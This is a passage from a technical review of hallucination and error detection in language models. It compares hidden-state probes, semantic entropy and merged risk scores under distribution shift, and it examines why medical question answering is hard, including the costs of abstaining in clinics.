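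Probing the hidden states during the reasoning removes that limitation, but the probe still misses many errors. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states at successive steps of long solutions written by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They trained and tested it on hard maths problems, so the study doesn't measure transfer. The probe is also more complex than a logistic regression, because it combines information from all the steps up to the current one.

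By the end of a solution, this probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracked or checked its work, had 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The probe's advantage was statistically clear, but below the 0.05 minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance for saying that a probe uses information in the hidden states. An operator who can see the reasoning could therefore get most of the benefit without access to activations.

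They also examined which errors the probe misses. They restarted the model from different points in each wrong solution, usually eight or sixteen times, and counted how often it went on to reach the right answer. This gave three groups:

- **Near misses:** the model still had a reasonable chance of reaching the right answer at every point tested.
- **Single-step failures:** the model had a chance until one step, such as a sign error, after which it almost never recovered.
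- **Capability gaps:** the model almost never reached the right answer, even when it started from the beginning.

For Qwen3-8B, the probe gave 81% of single-step failures at least a 50% chance of being right, compared with 47% of near misses. The rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of that for single-step failures. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors but withhold more correct solutions. The difference between single-step failures and near misses was much smaller for Qwen3-4B once Subhnil and colleagues controlled for problem length, difficulty and other factors.

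The pattern also depends on how the probe is trained. A second probe, trained on the same hidden states but with the success rates of the restarts as labels, tended to give single-step failures higher risk scores than near misses. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the new labels may not be the reason for the different pattern.

Sampling could help detect some of the errors that the first probe misses. After a near miss or a single-step failure, the model sometimes solves the same problem on another attempt, so its answers would differ and semantic entropy would rise. This would take a lot of compute, because every extra sample is another long solution.

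### Other models

A probe's weights apply only to the model it was trained on. The 300th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 300th number in another's, and the hidden states may differ in length. Problems can be harder to notice with a new version of the same model, because its hidden states may have the same length but different contents. The old probe would still produce scores, with no sign that they had become less reliable.

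An operator can instead use a probe on a second model that reads the text, for example when the model that wrote it is available only through an API. Srey and colleagues trained probes on one model's short answers and had that model read claims written by a different one. The table gives the average AUROC of the three-number probe over the same eight sets of texts.

| Model that wrote the text | Read by itself | Read by Qwen3-4B | Read by another model |
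|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 (Gemma-3-12B) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 (Qwen3-8B) |

The smaller Qwen3-4B did at least as well as the models that wrote the texts. Qwen3-4B received only the text, so its probe can't have detected the writing model's internal uncertainty. It may have detected how little probability Qwen3-4B assigned to each claim. But when Gemma read Qwen3-8B's claims, a probe on Gemma's attention had an AUROC of 0.44, worse than guessing.

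### What happens to a combined score

Distribution shift can damage a combined score in two ways. The probe may rank the new questions badly, and the combiner may give the probe more weight than its performance on those questions justifies. In the earlier example, question B (zero entropy, P(right) of 0.4) had a higher merged risk than question C (entropy of 0.80, P(right) of 0.9) because of the probe.

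That order makes sense if the probe works. If the questions come from a subject where the probe's output is unrelated to correctness, the 0.4 and the 0.9 are noise, but they still put B above C. Semantic entropy alone would have ranked C as riskier. The probe's weight should now be zero, but the combiner can't be refitted to reflect this without graded answers from the new subject.

A probe that overestimates P(right) causes a different problem. Suppose it raises every P(right) from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the order of the questions. With the weights from the same example, the merged risk for questions with zero entropy falls from 0.31 to 0.15, so a system with a threshold of 0.20 would answer all of them instead of none.

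Semantic entropy is less vulnerable to a change of subject, because computing it requires no correctness labels and so it isn't fitted to the old subject's errors. However, the model can still repeat a larger share of its errors across samples in the new subject, and a threshold tuned on the old one loses its guarantee.

The main experiment involved no shift, so it doesn't show whether a combined score holds up better or worse under shift than semantic entropy alone. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested a correctness probe under shift without combining it with an entropy score. Srey and colleagues combined internal signals with token probabilities and output entropy, but not with semantic entropy.

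Srey and colleagues provide the closest evidence, and their results are mixed. Merging output entropy with the two measures of variation between layers gave the best AUROC across formats, 0.75, but on the long texts it did no better than output entropy alone. Adding the average highest token probability to attention features raised their AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.57, the same as a probe on that probability alone. Merging therefore doesn't generally protect against shift, and every comparison should include a simple entropy score.

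### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to reset the threshold. On the city questions, the probe often ranked answers well and only the threshold was wrong. An operator could fix this with a set of graded answers from the new subject, without retraining the probe. But a new threshold can't help when the ranking has failed, as it did on GSM8K.

Training on varied questions also helps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on each of their datasets and found that the one trained on TriviaQA, the most varied, generally carried over best. The directions learned from the narrow datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that many of those probes had learned something specific to their subject.

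Varied training data is less useful if its format doesn't match the test data. In the long-text test, probes were trained on either about 7,000 short answers on many subjects or 256 claims from biographies. With the last hidden state, training on the biography claims gave better results on the eight other sets for all three models. With the three-number probe, the short answers were better for Qwen and slightly better for Gemma, and there was almost no difference for Llama.

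Graded answers from the actual task are more valuable, but mainly for that task. On the biographies from which the training claims came, a probe on Qwen3-8B's last hidden state had these AUROCs:

| Training data | Same set of biographies | Average of the eight other sets |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 short answers | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 64 biography claims | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 128 biography claims | 0.72 | 0.61 |
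| 256 biography claims | 0.78 | 0.62 |

With 256 claims, the probe went from nearly useless to fairly good on the biographies, but it improved little elsewhere. An operator who expects questions on several subjects would therefore need to grade some answers from each subject.

Choosing simpler probes is also a sensible precaution. Srey and colleagues found that neural-network probes generally carried over worse than linear ones, perhaps because they learn more patterns specific to the training data. The three-number probe shows that a probe with few inputs can be robust, but its results with Gemma on long texts were weak, so using few inputs isn't always enough.

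*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe without correctness labels. It samples several answers from the model, groups them by meaning, and turns the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question, plus "None of the above". For the leader of the bridge's painting crew, the options would be the three names the model gave and "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to the option containing its original answer. The probe is trained to predict this score from a hidden state, so the finished system doesn't need to sample.

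With Qwen2.5-32B, this probe did about as well as a correctness probe on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, it did substantially better than the correctness probe and also beat a semantic entropy probe (SEP). These comparisons used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). This score depends on both calibration and ranking, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain after an operator reset the threshold.

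The method can also be used to train a probe on questions from a new subject before anyone has graded the answers. But like a SEP, a probe trained this way can learn to rate an error as safe if the model repeats it in every sample.

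## Why is medicine a hard case?

Small open models get so few medical questions right that even a fairly good risk score can't pick out a set of mostly correct answers. MedicalQA, the third dataset in the main experiment by Phillips and colleagues, consists of multiple-choice exam questions converted to open-ended ones. Their four models answered only 17% to 23% correctly.

| Model | Answers right | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, merged | TCE, semantic entropy | TCE, merged |
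|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.3% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.3% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 21.5% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Merging the scores did not improve AUROC on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised Gemma's AUROC by 0.09 and lowered Ministral's by 0.14. As on the other datasets, merging helped when the probe was the better score and hurt when it was worse. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, so the smaller changes for Llama and Qwen could be due to chance.

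### What the TCE values mean

Gemma's merged TCE (target calibration error) of 0.657 almost certainly comes from the substitute value that Phillips and colleagues use when a system never answers. The merged score therefore had no usable threshold for Gemma, the model on which it had its highest medical AUROC, 0.79. Either no threshold met even the 30% target on the calibration questions, or the thresholds that did were so strict that no test question passed.

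A system with a lower TCE isn't necessarily safer. With semantic entropy alone, Gemma's TCE was 0.519, and the gaps varied between targets by as much as the targets did. This is consistent with a system that answered some questions and got about 69% of them wrong whatever the target. If so, adding the probe turned a system that was usually wrong when it answered into one that stayed silent, and this raised its TCE.

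The reverse probably happened with Qwen. With semantic entropy alone, its TCE was 0.598, about what it would get by abstaining on every question. Merging lowered the TCE to 0.374, with fairly similar gaps at all targets, so the merged system probably answered some questions and got around 55% of those wrong. The best result in the table, Ministral with semantic entropy, still missed its targets by an average of 20 percentage points.

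### Why AUPRC looks high

Semantic entropy does worse on medicine than on trivia when measured against chance, even though medicine looks like the easiest of the three subjects on AUPRC. Its average AUPRC is 0.88 on MedicalQA and 0.73 on TriviaQA. AUPRC measures how many of the flagged answers are wrong, so the chance level equals the share of all answers that are wrong, which is about 0.78 on MedicalQA and 0.39 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy covers 44% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on MedicalQA and 56% on TriviaQA.

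### How good would the score have to be?

Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right, and the system shows a fraction t of the right answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The error rate among the answers shown stays within a target α only if

f/t ≤ α/(1 − α) × a/(1 − a)

The models' average accuracy on TriviaQA is 61%. To keep errors to a target of 10% of the answers given, a wrong answer can be at most 0.17 times, or about a sixth, as likely to get through as a right one. On MedicalQA, where accuracy is 21.5%, the limit is 0.03, or about one thirty-third.

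To see what this does to coverage, assume that the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. At a target of 10%, the system could then answer these shares of all questions:

| | Model gets 61% right | Model gets 21.5% right |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of 0.83 (semantic entropy on TriviaQA) | 33% | 1.4% |
| AUROC of 0.70 (semantic entropy on MedicalQA) | 3.6% | practically none |

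Real scores don't follow this pattern exactly, but the calculation shows that low accuracy alone could account for most of the lost coverage. The system would answer about one question in seventy even if semantic entropy ranked medical answers as well as it ranks trivia answers.

Even a classifier with a high AUROC can accept many wrong medical answers. The classifier in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) uses statistics from the outputs of several models to judge each answer option in MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions. Its AUROC is 0.95, but only one option in four is right, and 19% of the options it marked as right were wrong. It also judged options that the exam supplied, which is a different task from judging a model's own answers.

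### Does the probe have too few right answers to learn from?

Low accuracy can also make the probe worse. With 700 training questions, the probes in the main experiment had only about 120 to 160 right answers to learn from. Phillips and colleagues suggest that low accuracy makes a probe harder to calibrate, but they didn't test this or any other cause of the poor medical results.

Larger experiments suggest that more examples would not be enough. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained linear probes on 8,000 MedQA questions in their original multiple-choice form, more than ten times as many training questions as in the main experiment. The AUROC was 0.51, about chance, for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), 0.70 for the 8-billion model and 0.74 for the 32-billion model.

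In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested three medically trained models and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B on over 20,000 questions from four medical datasets. They report AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 and conclude that a simple probe can reliably detect hallucinations. But the datasets ranged from very hard exam questions to an easy, automatically generated set on which the models erred only 2% to 7% of the time, so a probe could do well just by recognising which dataset a question came from. The last column of this table, calculated from the paper's error counts, gives the AUROC of a score based only on each dataset's error rate.

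| Model | MedQA answers right | Probe, MedQA only | Probe, all four datasets | Dataset error rate only, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 43% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | 26% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B (medical) | 25% | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 71% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the dataset a question comes from predicts whether the answer is right almost as well as the probe does. Within MedQA, where every question comes from the same dataset, their probes are only slightly better than chance. Meditron gave about 2,600 right answers to these questions, so a shortage of examples can't be the main reason.

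A better explanation is that the models got many MedQA answers right by luck. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right, which is about what Meditron and PMC-LLaMA scored. If most of a model's correct answers are lucky guesses, its hidden states contain nothing that could distinguish them from unlucky ones. Luck matters less on MedicalQA, where questions have no answer options and a guess is rarely right.

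The most accurate model in the table also has the best probe, and Mrykhin and Malykh's AUROCs rise with model size. Stronger models may therefore also be easier to probe on medical questions. The table is weak evidence about the effect of medical training itself, because the three medical models build on older and weaker general models.

An ordinary linear probe may also miss part of the signal. Mrykhin and Malykh added a few trainable vectors to the model's input and trained them together with the probe. This raised the AUROC on MedQA from 0.74 to 0.84 for the 32-billion-parameter model but made no reliable difference for the smallest model.

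### The conversion to open-ended questions, and the grading

Removing the options from an exam question can make it harder to grade. "Which drug should the doctor give next?" has one best answer among four options but may have several defensible answers without them. If the reference answer key lists only one, a judge may mark a good answer as wrong. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens on MedicalQA, so any effect on the results is speculative.

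Mistakenly accepting wrong answers does more damage when right answers are rare. If a judge accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones, about 3% of the answers it labeled "right" on TriviaQA would be wrong, compared with 16% on MedicalQA, where there are many more wrong answers to accept. The probe would learn from these labels, and even a system that withheld every wrong answer would appear to make errors.

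*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) gives some evidence on how well judge models grade medical text, though it doesn't use MedicalQA. A physician and a judge model both checked medical answers for several kinds of error. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 for counts of invented entities but only 0.42 for counts of misapplied medical terms. A second judge model agreed with the first slightly more than the physician did, at 0.80 and 0.50 for the same two counts. So agreement between two judge models doesn't prove that a doctor would agree with them.

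### Is specialist knowledge the problem?

Linear probes can work on medical content. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) showed four models exam questions, each with an answer attached, and asked whether the answer was correct. They trained probes on 400 MedQA questions, each shown once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. On 100 other questions, the probes' AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.80.

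These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer using the test questions. Recognising a right answer is also easier than producing one, and half the answers in their data were right by design. The probe's average is still well above the 0.66 on MedicalQA, so the difficulty there probably comes more from the models' low accuracy or the form of the task than from the medical subject matter.

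The probes detected errors at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in all 16 combinations of model and writing style. For Qwen2.5-7B on questions written in a patient's style, the AUROC was 0.88 for rare diseases and 0.75 for common ones. The researchers identified rare diseases by keyword, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Specialties differed more, with average AUROC ranging from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology. Mishra and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this is because kidney disease has a distinctive vocabulary, while the symptoms of rheumatic diseases overlap with those of many other conditions.

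### Ambiguous questions

A patient may ask whether they can take ibuprofen without mentioning their kidney disease. The right response is to ask for more information, and a different kind of probe can help detect when this is needed. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite clear exam questions as vague ones, for example by leaving out clinical details. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of each question to distinguish the clear versions from the vague ones.

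The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and almost 1.00 across four models and three question sets, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy on the same task. The probe also added little delay, and answers took just over a second, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy. Some of this success may come from the way the rewriting model leaves out details, which is more regular than the vagueness of real patients.

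A model can answer a clear question wrongly, so detecting vague questions doesn't catch every error. Liu and colleagues state that their probe won't detect false medical information in a clearly worded question. They simulated clarification by replacing each flagged question with its original version. For Qwen2.5-7B on questions from MedQA, this raised accuracy from 49% to 59%, so 41% of the answers were still wrong. Every question in that test was vague, so the accuracy gain doesn't account for the inconvenience to users who are asked to clarify questions that were already clear.

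Ambiguity of this kind probably doesn't explain the poor results on MedicalQA, because the dataset comes from the same sort of exam questions that Liu and colleagues used as their clear versions. Converting the questions to open-ended form could have introduced some ambiguity, but Phillips and colleagues did not measure it.

### From trivia to medicine, and from one exam to another

A probe trained on general questions may not work on medical ones, which is a problem for a hospital without graded medical answers. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on Gemma 3 12B's answers to TriviaQA and school maths problems, then tested them on MedQA. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.51 and the version with trainable vectors had 0.53, so neither was useful. The answer format also changed, from short answers and worked solutions to multiple choice, and a change of format can ruin a probe by itself. A test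 with open-ended medical questions would show how much of the loss is due to the subject.

Even medical training data doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on other medical questions. Mishra and colleagues changed one thing at a time and measured the average effect on AUROC:

| Change from the training questions | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | −0.03 |
| New writing styles (patient's words, clinical notes, slang) | −0.10 |
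| Medical questions from MMLU, another exam benchmark | −0.12 |
| MedMCQA, questions from Indian medical entrance exams | −0.21 |

On MedMCQA the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in the style of MedQA, but the AUROC stayed at 0.56, so question style wasn't the cause. They suspect that MedMCQA's wrong options mislead the models in a different way, although they reached this view by elimination.

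Vankadaru and colleagues got a very different result for a similar change when the probe judged the model's own answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on MedQA had an AUROC of 0.82 on MedMCQA, higher than on MedQA itself. For the three medical models, the AUROC on MedMCQA was only 0.47 to 0.65. Whether a probe trained on one exam works on another therefore seems to depend on the model and on whose answers the probe judges.

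The threshold may not carry over between writing styles either. For one of Mishra and colleagues' models, the best threshold on the probe's estimate that an answer is correct ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. If a hospital tuned its threshold on textbook-style questions and then received doctors' shorthand, its model could answer almost everything or almost nothing.

### Semantic entropy on medical images

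Semantic entropy is easy to install because it needs no training labels and works through an API. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes it as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", but a radiology experiment suggests that it is less effective in that role than this description implies.

In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o. They sampled 15 answers to each question and withheld a response if the entropy across those answers was above a quarter of the maximum. Accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 (47%) that the system still answered. A medical student graded the answers and referred uncertain cases to two senior radiologists, so the labels are probably better than a judge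 model's.

The system mostly answered the easy questions:

| Question | Asked | Right, answering all | Answered after filtering | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 125 | 82% | 114 | 84% |
| Plane of the image | 125 | 71% | 105 | 79% |
| Organ shown | 125 | 70% | 75 | 77% |
| Abnormality shown | 125 | 14% | 11 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 206 | 34% | 29 | 48% |

Much of the rise in accuracy came from the system dropping the hard questions. The first three kinds of question, which a radiologist rarely needs help with, make up 88% of those it answered. It answered only 40 of the 331 questions about abnormalities and diagnoses, and got 22 of those 40 wrong.

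With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the filter did worse on abnormalities. The system answered 31 of the 125 questions and got 28 wrong, so the model was repeating its mistakes across samples. Wienholt and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4o method costs about $0.72 per question, mostly for comparing the sampled answers with one another.

### What abstaining costs in a clinic

Every question the system declines becomes work for someone else or goes unanswered. Vankadaru and colleagues report how many false alarms their probes raise, which gives a rough idea of the load. Llama-3.1-8B got 20.8% of their questions wrong. For every 1,000 questions, the figures work out as follows:

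| Share of errors caught | Questions referred | Right answers among them | Errors among the answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 178 | 74 | 104 of 822 (13%) |
| 90% | 452 | 265 | 21 of 548 (4%) |

Suppose a pharmacist needs five minutes for each referred question. Catching 90% of the errors would take about 38 hours, 22 of them spent on questions the model had answered correctly. Answering all 1,000 questions without the model would take 83 hours, so the system would still save time, provided the 21 remaining errors are acceptable. These figures come from the four datasets combined, where recognising the dataset helps the probe. A clinic that handles only questions of similar difficulty would probably see more frequent false alarms.

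Correcting suspected errors automatically would avoid the referrals, but Vankadaru and colleagues found no reliable way to do this. They adjusted the activations most closely associated with hallucinations, but this did not change the model's accuracy significantly more than control adjustments did in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. For now, a probe's warning can only lead to a referral or a refusal.

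A hospital pharmacist can supply the 265 right answers that the system withheld. Someone using a health app at night may have nobody to ask, and may delay treatment or rely on a worse source. Selective risk counts only the wrong answers a system gives, but withholding a correct warning about a drug interaction could do that user as much harm as giving a wrong one.

Errors and refusals also affect some patients more than others. If the risk score separates right answers from wrong ones well in nephrology but badly in rheumatology, a single threshold will tend to give rheumatology patients more errors, more refusals or both. Separate thresholds can bring both specialties' error rates within the same limit, but only by refusing more of the rheumatology questions.

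Errors differ in severity too. Naming the wrong plane of an image and missing a tumour each count as one error in selective risk, so a system can meet its target even if most of its mistakes are dangerous. A hospital could set a stricter threshold for questions about doses and diagnoses, but evidence from radiology suggests the system would then answer hardly any of them.
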